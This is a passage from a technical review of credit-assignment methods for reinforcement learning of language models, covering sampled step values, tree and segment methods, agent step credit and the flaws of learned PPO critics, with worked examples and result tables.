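On MATH, VinePPO's updates took longer than PPO's, averaging 380 seconds compared with 80 for the small model and 583 compared with 312 for the larger one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates. The small model needed 9 times fewer updates and 3.0 times less elapsed time, and the larger one needed 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.51 times less time. The larger model's figures are consistent. For the small model, however, 9 times fewer updates at 4.75 times the duration would make VinePPO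 only 1.9 times faster, so the reported 3.0 can be right only if VinePPO's early updates were much faster than its average.

At the same training accuracy, VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods. This suggests that models trained with it learned more and memorised less from each problem. However, the test problems came from the same two collections as the training problems, so the result is only weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of problem.

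To examine the errors of PPO's critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution and estimated the true value of each with 256 continuations. For most of training, the critic for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH picked the best step little more often than the 20% expected from random guessing, while VinePPO's sampled estimates picked it far more often. Yet the critics explained 70% to 90% of the variance in values, which by the usual measure means they were well trained. A critic can achieve this by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it gives neighbouring steps nearly the same value. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, whereas the sampled estimates became more accurate because the outcome depends less on chance when more of the solution is already written.

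### The cost of long solutions

A solution of T steps has T points to value: the start and the end of every step except the last. A continuation from the end of step t has to write roughly the T − t steps that remain. The extra text therefore comes to

K × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = K · T(T + 1)/2 steps

The cost grows with the square of the length. The table assumes nine continuations per point and 50 tokens per step.

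| | 10-step solution | 200-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the solution | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Continuations | 90 | 1,800 |
| Extra text | about 25,000 tokens | about 9 million tokens |
| Extra text as a multiple of the solution | 50 | 905 |

Kazemnejad and colleagues used 512 solutions per update and report generating up to 30,000 tokens per second with the 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors. At that speed, generating the extra text for one update would take about 7 minutes with 10-step solutions and 43 hours with 200-step solutions. The original VinePPO is therefore practical for the short solutions of 2024 but not for models that reason over tens of thousands of tokens.

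### Longer segments

One way to reduce sampling is to estimate values at fewer points. Dividing the 200-step solution into ten segments of 20 steps cuts the extra text from 9 million tokens to about 500,000. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses segments that need not end at a natural break in the reasoning. Its method for short solutions, SPO-chain, looks for tokens to which the policy gave a low probability, because the solution could easily have gone another way there, and ends a segment after every five. It samples nine continuations at each boundary and gives the segment's advantage only to the low-probability tokens, on the assumption that the near-certain ones did not affect the outcome.

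With RhoMath on GSM8K, this method scored 56.7%, 6 to 12 percentage points above PPO and GRPO. It also beat VinePPO with less sampling time. Ending a segment after every two uncertain tokens was only slightly better than after every five, but ending it after every 100 was much worse, so dividing the solution into segments clearly helps, but making them very short adds little.

However, much of SPO-chain's gain over GRPO may not come from segment values. When Guo and colleagues restricted GRPO's updates to low-probability tokens, while still assigning credit to the answer as a whole, its accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.6%. SPO-chain leads this stronger version by 3.1 points. These results are for one small model on primary-school problems.

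### Shared beginnings

Tree methods also reduce the amount of text generated, by training on the continuations instead of discarding them. Several solutions share a beginning and then branch, so the policy generates the shared part only once. As in tree search, these methods estimate the value of a branching point from the outcomes below it.

SPO-tree, Guo and colleagues' version for long reasoning, samples six first segments, six second segments after each first segment, and six endings after each second segment, which gives 216 complete solutions. A segment's advantage is its value minus the average value of the segments that share its parent.

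SPO-tree was tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The comparison left out VinePPO, which was impractical for outputs as long as this model's. On 500 MATH problems, the size of the gain depended on how many tokens the model was allowed per answer.

| Token limit | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
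| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

When the model has ample tokens to answer, SPO-tree's lead over GRPO shrinks to less than a point. With SPO-tree, the model seems mainly to have learned to reach its answers in fewer tokens, which is useful, rather than to solve more problems.

In *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), branches start where the policy is most uncertain about the next token. The policy writes six complete solutions, and the program picks the two most uncertain points in each and samples two new endings from each point. That makes 30 solutions for about as many generated tokens as 16 separate ones. The credit for a step is the sum of two differences:

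credit = [V(step) − V(start)] + [V(step) − V(parent)]

The second term is the ordinary advantage, and the first also credits the step for everything before it. The researchers divide the sum by the square root of the number of solutions that contain the step, so that shared early steps don't dominate the update. These values are very rough because many points have only three to five solutions below them, and a branch that doesn't split again has one.

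Across six mathematics and programming benchmarks, TreeRL raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model to 44.5%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary training with the same number of generated tokens. TreeRL also trained on nearly twice as many solutions. When Hou and colleagues used only 16 of its 30 solutions, the average dropped to 41.3%, no better than ordinary training. In this experiment, at least part of the benefit came from getting more training examples out of the same text. Sampling also took about twice as long, because the endings can't start until the first solutions are complete.

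*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) lists later tree methods that refine how credit passes through the tree (TEMPO and TreeAdv) or reuse more of the stored computation for shared text (TreePO). In their June 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues still call search inside the training loop a largely open research area.

### Checking one decisive segment

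For an agent that uses tools, a step is an action, such as a search or a click. Sampling continuations works in principle as it does for mathematics, except that the program must restore the environment as well as the text before each continuation, with the same page open or the same objects in the room. A simulator can do this, but a live website often can't, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Each continuation may also involve dozens of slow tool calls, so it matters even more to choose carefully which steps to sample from.

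Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (September 2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, sample continuations around only one segment per task. Their method, PROVER, builds on GRPO with groups of eight runs. When some but fewer than half of the runs succeed, a judge model compares one successful run with the failures and picks up to four consecutive actions that may have made the difference. PROVER restores the environment just before and just after this segment, and the current policy makes eight fresh attempts from each point. If the success rate is higher after the segment than before it, PROVER adds the increase to the GRPO credit of the segment's tokens. Otherwise it leaves their credit unchanged.

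Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on household tasks in a text simulator (ALFWorld), purchases in a simulated shop (WebShop), and questions that require document searches. The table shows average success across the three types of task.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as PROVER | 53.6% | 59.8% |
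| SPO-chain | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| SPO-tree | 42.4% | 60.4% |
| A language model's verdicts used directly as credit | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Neither extra runs alone nor checking random segments helped. With random segments, the larger model averaged 59.7%, slightly below plain GRPO. In the search task, only 19.5% of random segments earned a bonus, compared with 62.5% of those chosen by the default judge. The method therefore needed the judge to choose the segments, although a larger judge from the same family gave worse results than the default. With the 4-billion-parameter model, PROVER generated only 2% to 17% more text per update than GRPO. Updates took 10% longer on the household tasks and 62% longer on the search task.

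The reported error ranges come from repeated evaluations, so they do not measure variation between training runs. Keeping only increases also biases the bonuses upward. If a segment has no effect and the success rate is one half, comparing eight attempts from before the segment with eight from after it will still show an increase 40% of the time, and the average bonus for such a segment is about 0.1. VinePPO avoids this bias because it keeps the negative estimates too.

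### Credit from repeated states

When several runs of an agent on one task pass through exactly the same state, such as the same product page, the rest of each run serves as a continuation from that state, so no extra sampling is needed. GiGPO, an earlier method, groups such runs and compares what followed to estimate local credit. It adds this credit, with a fixed weight, to GRPO's credit for the whole run. However, the outcome of a single run is a poor measure of one action.

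*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example from WebShop. Two runs both clicked on the right flavour of meat snack and ended in the right purchase. One took 8 steps, and the other took 23 because it returned to the search results. GiGPO discounts late rewards, so the same correct click received a credit of +3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one.

AdaStep sets the weight of the local credit separately for each state:

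credit = A(run) + w(s) · A(local)

The researchers chose w(s) to minimise the expected squared difference between the weighted local credit and the action's true advantage. If the runs through a state are independent, the solution is

w(s) = Var[Q(s, a)] / Var[R | s]

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s. The numerator measures how much Q(s, a) varies between actions, and the denominator measures how much returns vary overall, so the weight is the share of the variation that is due to the choice of action. If all of the variation is due to luck and later decisions, the weight is zero and only the credit for the whole run remains.

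Suppose two actions are equally common in some state, and one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%. Ignoring discounting, the variance between the actions is 1/16 and the total variance is 1/4, so the weight is 1/4. Even with this large a difference between the actions, a single outcome is weak evidence of which was better. For the meat snack, AdaStep changed the two credits to +1.07 and +0.35.

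Wang and colleagues tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments. Success rates were 0.5 to 9.4 percentage points higher than with GiGPO, and computing the credit took about 1% longer. AdaStep can estimate a group's weight only if the group contains at least two different actions, each with at least two outcomes. For other groups with varying returns, the researchers kept the local credit at full strength. The gain came partly from this choice, not only from the shrinkage formula. On WebShop, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 82.4% of the time with full-strength credit but 77.0% when these groups received the average weight, slightly less than GiGPO's 77.6%.

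In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weight of the local credit depends on how improbable the agent's response was under its own policy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 96.9% on ALFWorld with these weights and 93.1% with the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each run lowered the result to 88.5%, which suggests that it matters which steps get the larger weights. All these methods need states that repeat exactly, which happens in a simulated shop but almost never in a written proof.

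### Correcting a step instead of valuing it

Sampling continuations gives little signal on problems that a model almost never solves, because nearly every estimated value is zero. In *InT* (Intervention Training), Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed 128 times in a row. They located the first error in a failed solution and sampled 32 continuations from different points.

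| The model continues from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty step | 0.071% | 29 |
| The point just before it | 0.073% | 31 |
| A corrected step in its place | 1.56% | 80 |

The faulty step had an advantage close to zero, since the model would have failed anyway. Estimating every step's value, however precisely, would therefore teach the model very little here. But replacing the faulty step raised the success rate by a factor of about 22.

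To write the correction, the same model compares its own failed solution with a reference solution, identifies the first wrong step and proposes a single replacement. This is easier than solving the problem. The researchers keep a correction only if it doesn't reveal the final answer and at least one of 32 continuations from it succeeds. They fine-tune the model on the correct steps before the error followed by the correction, then train it with ordinary GRPO. They leave the rest of the successful solution out of the fine-tuning data because including it nearly halved the number of problems the model could solve afterwards. InT still samples continuations, but only from one point in each solution, and uses them to filter corrections.

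On 40 olympiad-level problems from IMO-AnswerBench, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Most of that rise came from GRPO, which reached 23.5% without the corrections. The reported average is 33.7 with InT and 28.3 with GRPO alone, but it includes the score on the training problems. Without those problems, the averages over the four test sets are 34.9 and 32.0, a gain of about 3 points for one small model. Yang and colleagues did not compare InT with a process reward model or with sampled step values, so it is unclear how much of the gain those methods would have achieved.

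InT also depends heavily on its reference solutions. When the model proposed corrections without a reference solution, the success rate after a correction was only 0.17%.

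## Learned critics and why they miss changes between steps

Sampling continuations gives unbiased step values, but the policy has to generate far more text than it trains on. A critic avoids this extra generation by learning from solutions the policy has already generated, and it can then predict a value at every token in a single pass. But a finished solution has only one outcome, so the data doesn't directly show what any one step was worth. Critics trained on such data tend to distinguish promising solutions from hopeless ones but not good steps from bad ones, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found when they examined PPO's critic.

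### The critic's targets

For each position t in a finished solution, training moves the critic's prediction V(sₜ) towards a target Gₜ by reducing the squared error (V(sₜ) − Gₜ)². A position is usually a token, but the example here uses whole steps to keep it short.

The simplest target is the final outcome R, copied to every position. Like a label from a single continuation, it is unbiased but very noisy.

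A bootstrapped target uses the critic's own prediction one position later, V(sₜ₊₁), and uses R only at the last position. It usually varies less because it depends only on the next step, but it inherits any error in that later prediction. The λ-return mixes the two:

Gₜ = (1 − λ) · V(sₜ₊₁) + λ · Gₜ₊₁

The target at the last position is R, and the values on the right come from a frozen copy of the critic. Setting λ = 0 gives the bootstrapped target, and λ = 1 makes R the target at every position. The table shows the targets for the failed solution to the counting problem, assuming the critic already predicts the success rates measured there.

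| Partial solution | Current prediction | Target, λ = 0 | Target, λ = 0.5 | Target, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After step 1 (restatement) | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After step 2 (good plan) | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| After step 3 (miscount) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 0, the targets reflect the good plan and the miscount. With λ = 1, every target is 0, even the one that follows the good plan. Over many solutions, the λ = 1 targets average to the true values, whereas the λ = 0 targets do so only if the critic's predictions are right. A new critic that predicts 0.5 everywhere would get a bootstrapped target of 0.5 at every position except the last, so the outcome would affect its prediction there first and its earlier predictions only slowly.

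Intermediate values of λ have a related problem on long texts, because the outcome's weight in a target shrinks by a factor of λ for every token between the target and the end. At λ = 0.95, the outcome has a weight of only 0.6% in a target 100 tokens before the end.

Bootstrapping can also make a bad critic look accurate. The usual check on a critic is its explained variance, 1 − Var(target − prediction) / Var(target), which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a constant guess. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that a critic with λ = 0.99 quickly approached an explained variance of 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The critic was fitting targets made largely of its own earlier predictions. With the observed outcome as the target, training became more stable, and explained variance again measured how well the critic predicted outcomes.

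### The repairs of 2025

PPO had a poor reputation on long solutions by early 2025, when *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traced its failures to two faults in the critic. A new critic starts out badly biased, and the outcome's influence fades over thousands of tokens. The paper's method, VC-PPO, trains the critic on solutions from the initial policy before the policy changes. It also uses a λ of 1.0 for the critic's target and a separate λ of 0.95 for the policy's credit.

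*VAPO* (2025) kept both repairs and made the policy's λ depend on the solution's length L, with λ = 1 − 1/(αL). The outcome's weight in the credit for the first token is then about e^(−1/α) at any length, or 14% for α = 0.5. Later results suggest that useful values of λ are very close to 1. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher rewards with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1. Over 8,192 tokens, the lower setting reduces the outcome's weight to 40%. Several earlier studies had compared 1 only with much smaller values such as 0.95, which reduce the outcome's weight to almost zero at that length.

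Researchers found more of these practical faults in 2026. Qi and colleagues noticed that a critic with an ordinary output layer can predict success probabilities below 0 or above 1, and that limiting its output range improved training. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found that dropping solutions cut off at the length limit teaches the critic the chance of success among finished solutions only. The policy can then hit the limit more and more often while its measured reward improves. Fixing these faults makes critics more stable, but they can still give nearly the same value to every step of a solution.

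### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested whether a critic's predictions follow the rises and falls in value within a solution. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on about 17,000 competition problems, then estimated the value at 19 points in each of 64 solutions, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The estimated values often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. As training went on, the critic got better at telling successful solutions from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each solution.

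*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter model. The critic correctly predicted the direction of changes in value 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In one solution, the model falsely claimed that x = 0 was the only answer, and the estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.04.

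Li and colleagues found the same pattern without a language model, in FrozenLake, a simulated maze in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. As they enlarged the maze while keeping the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate.

Part of their explanation follows from the squared error itself. Suppose a critic makes T predictions v₁, …, v_T on one solution, with mean v̄, and the target at every position is R. Each error can be split into two parts:

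vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring this and averaging over the positions gives three terms. The cross term is 2(v̄ − R) times the average of (vₜ − v̄), which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. What remains is

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The first term on the right measures how far the average prediction is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the solution, so the loss on any one solution penalizes the critic for predicting different values at different steps.

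In the counting example, the values before the four steps are 4/8, 4/8, 7/8 and 2/8. Their mean is 17/32, or about 0.53, and the outcome is 0.

| Critic's predictions | Mean term | Variance term | Loss on this solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured values | 0.282 | 0.050 | 0.332 |
| 17/32 at every position | 0.282 | 0 | 0.282 |

A critic that knows nothing about the steps therefore has a lower loss here than one that predicts every value correctly.

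This does not mean that squared error is the wrong loss. For a single partial solution s, averaging over everything that might follow gives

E[(v − R)²] = (v − V(s))² + V(s)(1 − V(s))

The last term does not depend on the prediction v, so the average loss is lowest when v equals the true value. If the policy finished the counting problem many times from each of the four points, the measured values would have an average loss of 0.199 and the flat prediction 0.249. The flat critic's loss, which was 0.050 lower than that of the measured values on the failed solution, would then be 0.050 higher.

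Flattening must therefore come from how the critic learns from limited data. The policy almost never writes the same long partial solution twice, so the critic is trained on only one outcome for each and has to generalize from similar texts. The most similar texts in the batch are neighbouring positions in the same solution, which all have the same target. Li and colleagues trained on 512 solutions at a time. If each solution were 2,000 tokens long, a batch would contain about a million targets but only 512 outcomes.

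These repeated targets also push the critic in nearly the same direction. The update to its output layer from position t is proportional to (V(sₜ) − R) · hₜ, where hₜ is the critic's internal representation of the text so far. Texts at neighbouring positions differ by one token and have similar representations, so their updates add up instead of teaching the critic to tell them apart. Li and colleagues also measured this similarity in the full gradients and found that it declined with the distance between positions.

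A critic whose predictions barely change between steps provides little step-level credit. At λ = 1, a constant prediction of 17/32 would give all four steps −17/32. This is uniform credit again, but it requires training a second large model. At λ = 0, the first three steps would get no credit.

### Training the critic at fewer positions

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose computing the critic's loss at only a few widely spaced positions. Their method, SP3O, uses the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each solution, and adds one at 95% for solutions of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the rest of PPO stays the same. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem.

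| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 17.95% | 37.60% | 39.26% | 45.57% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.58% | 48.50% | 47.91% | 50.51% |

SP3O's gain over PPO is 8 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one. SP3O also had the highest average score on benchmarks outside mathematics. With the smaller model, it produced longer solutions than PPO, so some of its gain may come from longer reasoning.

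The number and placement of positions both mattered. With 3, 4 or 8 positions per solution, the 4-billion-parameter model earned higher training rewards than with ordinary PPO, but with 16 or 64, most of the gain disappeared.

| Positions used for the critic's loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All tokens (ordinary PPO) | 37.60% |
| Three at random | 36.59% |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.65% |
| 30%, 60% and 90% | 45.57% |

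Li and colleagues take this as support for their explanation based on correlation between neighbouring tokens. But the closest two of three random positions are, on average, an eighth of the solution apart, or 250 tokens in a solution of 2,000. If correlation between nearby tokens were the main problem, random positions should have produced much of the gain, yet they did slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Regular coverage of the later part of the solution may matter more. Removing the extra position at 95% lowered accuracy from 45.57% to 44.10% and raised the rate of repetitive text from 1% to 18%.

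Li and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions with sampled values. The squared error of SP3O's critic was 36%, 11% and 21% lower at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a solution. The critic was trained at these positions, so the comparison is weaker evidence of its accuracy on the tokens in between, although its curves for individual solutions also followed the sampled values more closely.

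Wang and colleagues instead build the changes into the critic. Their method, TPPO, rests on Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the odds of success are V/(1 − V), then writing a step multiplies the odds by

P(step | success) / P(step | failure)

This ratio compares how often solutions that eventually succeed and solutions that eventually fail continue with that step. In the example, the miscount lowers the value from 7/8 to 2/8 and the odds from 7 to 1/3, so solutions that fail must write it 21 times as often as those that succeed. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so TPPO's critic outputs a change in log-odds at each token, adds up the changes so far and converts the sum into a probability. It trains on the same final outcomes as an ordinary critic.

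TPPO raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 34.6% to 41.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 37.5% to 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The evidence is weaker that better tracking of steps produced these gains. When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and changed only the form of the critic, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of a change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. During full training, the gap was 4 to 7 points over the last four checkpoints.

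The baselines also differ widely between the two papers. Qwen3-8B-Base trained with ordinary PPO scored 37.5% in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 48.5% in Li and colleagues', on nearly the same benchmarks but with different training problems. This 11-point difference is larger than the gain from either method, and TPPO's best result for this model is below the other paper's ordinary PPO result.

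### Critics that reason before scoring

An ordinary critic reads a partial solution and immediately outputs a number. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gives the critic too little computation, since it may have to work through part of the remaining solution to know whether the attempt will succeed. Results in complexity theory show that some value functions require more sequential computation than a transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, can do in one pass. These results concern worst cases, and they do not establish that school or competition mathematics is one of those cases.

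Their experimental evidence is more direct. They held the policy fixed and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. The critics' error was about the same at every size but varied sharply with the random seed.

Their method, GenAC, has the critic write out its reasoning and then give a whole number from 0 to 10, which a program converts to a value between 0 and 1. The prompt includes the policy's size and its recent average success rate, and asks the critic to judge how capable the policy is from the partial solution. In the counting example, such a critic could recount the numbers divisible by both 2 and 5, find the miscount, and then estimate how likely this particular policy is to catch it. After some initial examples written by GPT-5, the critic trains by reinforcement learning with the reward

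1 − (R − v̂)²

where v̂ is its prediction and R the observed outcome. As with an ordinary squared-error loss, the best prediction is the true value.

A critic's accuracy depends as much on familiarity with the policy as on mathematical ability. GPT-5, prompted with the same information about the policy, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 could presumably find more errors in the solutions, but it had not been trained to predict which ones this policy would repair.

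The reasoning critic was also better at choosing between steps. Among four continuations of a partial solution, it picked the best 49% of the time, compared with 39% for an ordinary critic and 25% for chance. With eight continuations, the figures were 33%, 20% and 12.5%.

Shan and colleagues then tested both critics on problems increasingly unlike the training set.

| Problems | Difference from training | Ordinary critic's error | Reasoning critic's error | Reduction |
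|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | none | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 | mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science questions) | high | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The ordinary critic's error nearly doubles on MATH-500 but is lower on the two less familiar sets, so error does not consistently grow with unfamiliarity. Problem difficulty probably explains much of this. If a policy almost always fails on AIME, a critic can achieve a small squared error by predicting values near zero, whether or not it can evaluate the solutions. Comparing the two critics within each row is more informative, and the reasoning critic's lead is larger on all three unfamiliar sets than on the training distribution.

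GenAC improved the policy less than it improved the critic. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 51.90% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with GenAC, 50.39% with VC-PPO and 50.22% with GRPO. Most of the improvement came from two small contest sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. GenAC needed about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO. It assigns values to segments of several tokens and VC-PPO to single tokens, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

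### Giving the critic the answer

Training problems usually come with a known answer, which the critic can take as input but the policy must not. Venkatraman and colleagues call a critic with such extra input a privileged value function. In the counting example, a critic given the answer 40 can detect after step 3 that subtracting 65 from 100 will give a wrong result, without having to count the multiples itself.

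The extra input must not bias the policy gradient. Let z be the extra information, s the partial solution, a the next token and b(s, z) the critic's prediction. If z is independent of a once s is known, the prediction contributes nothing to the average gradient:

E[b(s, z) · ∇ log π(a | s)] = E[b(s, z)] · Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = E[b(s, z)] · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. A reference answer satisfies the condition because it was fixed before the policy wrote anything. Other solutions to the same problem and their rewards also satisfy it, if the policy sampled them separately. The condition excludes later tokens of the same solution, its final reward and later feedback from a tool, because they can depend on the token in question. If the critic received the final reward, for example, it could predict R exactly, every advantage R −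 V would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. As with any critic, the guarantee also assumes λ = 1.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model in four experiments. The privileged critic led to the highest training reward in each.

| Task | Extra information for the critic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles, one solution per problem | the answer | above an ordinary critic |
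| Reasoning puzzles, eight per problem | the answer | slightly above an ordinary critic, and above the group average |
| Predicting a program's inputs or outputs | three other solutions and their rewards | above both, although an ordinary critic was slightly below the group average |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | the completed grid | above both, with the largest gain over an ordinary critic |

Here "group average" means training with GRPO's baseline and no critic. The Sudoku result fits Shan and colleagues' argument about computation. An ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid, while a critic given the completed grid only has to compare the two. In each experiment, the privileged critic also explained more of the variation in rewards than the ordinary one. The results are training rewards from two or three runs per method, so they show faster learning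 on the training tasks but not whether performance improves on new ones.

A better critic can cause a policy to overfit sooner. When Qi and colleagues gave the critic the reference answers on a deliberately small set of 1,460 problems, the policy's training reward rose faster, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked and began to decline earlier.

If a critic is unreliable at first, it need not be used at full strength. Venkatraman and colleagues also mix its prediction with the average reward of the other solutions in the group, b̄:

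baseline = (1 − ρ) · b̄ + ρ · V(s)

Training starts at ρ = 0 and, after each batch, changes ρ to the value that would have best predicted the rewards. This mixture, called TETHER, beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. On Sudoku, the ordinary critic did worse than the plain group average, and TETHER closed most but not all of that gap.

### Predicting a distribution over values

A categorical critic divides the range of possible values into bins and outputs a probability for each. *Start Classifying* (2026) tested such a critic with 101 bins. Its training target is a narrow bell curve around the usual value target, spread over neighbouring bins, and its loss is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. PPO uses only the average of the predicted distribution, Σ pᵢzᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of bin i and zᵢ is its centre.

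When rewards are 0 or 1, the chance of success fully determines the distribution of outcomes from any partial solution. The extra bins therefore add no information beyond that single number, and any benefit from them must come from easier learning. The paper acknowledges this and tests several forms of target on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Critic | Average accuracy, five contest sets |
|---|---|
| One number, squared error (PPO) | 15.88% |
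| Two bins, success or failure | 15.50% |
| 101 bins, all probability on the nearest | 14.86% |
| 101 bins, probability shared between the nearest two | 17.55% |
| 101 bins, bell curve | 18.74% |

The gain appeared when the target was spread over neighbouring bins, which encodes that 0.6 is closer to 0.7 than to 0.1. Adding bins alone didn't help, and neither did treating success as a yes-or-no classification. With the categorical critic, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 48.1%, compared with 38.5% for ordinary PPO and 40.7% for the untrained model. On questions that require web searches, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.1% with the categorical critic and 44.9% with PPO.

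The categorical critic was also better calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities were closer to the observed success rates. Its Brier score, a squared-error measure for probability forecasts where lower is better, was 19% lower on partial solutions to AIME problems. The ordinary critic was worst where success was unlikely but possible, because it tended to predict values that were too high. In those cases, failed solutions received an average credit of −0.60, while the rare successes received only +0.23.

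None of these measurements tests whether the critic follows changes between neighbouring steps. The target is still one outcome for the whole solution, repeated at every position, so a categorical critic could in principle be well calibrated on average and still assign nearly the same value to every step. *DFPO* (2026) goes further and carries a whole distribution, represented as quantiles, through the advantage calculation. This is meant to preserve information about uncertainty that the average discards.

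### When a critic is worth its cost, and what large training runs report

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method by two numbers. One is c, the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true policy gradient, which equals 1 when the two point the same way. The other is ν, which measures how noisy the gradient is. For a batch of B solutions, the expected alignment with the true gradient is about

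c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of ν but cannot raise the alignment above c. A critic typically lowers the noise ν, but bootstrapping from an imperfect critic also lowers c. For example, if PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000, then with 64 solutions per batch the alignment is 0.50 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. GRPO overtakes PPO at a batch of 1,500, and at 4,096 the alignment is 0.79 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO. Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, where it closely matched the measured alignment.

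Their language-model results follow the same pattern. With a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version at batches of 1,024 and above. With a 4-billion-parameter agent working in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO needed an estimated 91 GPU-hours to match a result that took GRPO 342, but GRPO needed less compute at the largest batch. The terminal results come from one training run per setting. The critics also had access to reference answers or grading tests, so a critic without them might do worse.

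This makes critics most attractive for agents, whose long runs take a lot of time and compute to collect. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a critic so that training needs only one run per task and never waits for the slowest run in a group. The paper keeps the critic up to date by training it more often than the policy and freezing its attention layers, the parts that combine information across the text.

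*T1* (2026), which also trains terminal agents, uses a separate critic as large as the policy, sets λ to 1, and trains the critic on a full pass through the tasks before the first policy update. In preliminary runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, the critic's explained variance was −39 when its learning rate was ten times the policy's, meaning its errors varied 40 times as much as the returns it was supposed to predict. Doubling the critic's learning rate raised explained variance to 0.11, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Qi and colleagues report that their critic matched or exceeded a group-based method on models of up to 30 billion parameters while using one solution per problem. The 30-billion-parameter models are mixtures of experts, which use only about a tenth of their parameters for each token.

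At least one commercial model has also been trained with a critic. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent from the Chinese company Kuaishou, lists PPO with an "asymmetric" critic and "hindsight-augmented value estimation" among its methods. An asymmetric critic receives inputs that the policy does not. If the hindsight includes the final reward of the run being scored, it does not meet Venkatraman and colleagues' condition for an unbiased gradient. The model ranked second to Opus 4.8 on repository-level software engineering, but its training also included new environments, filtered data and the merging of several specialist models, so we cannot tell from the ranking how much the critic contributed.

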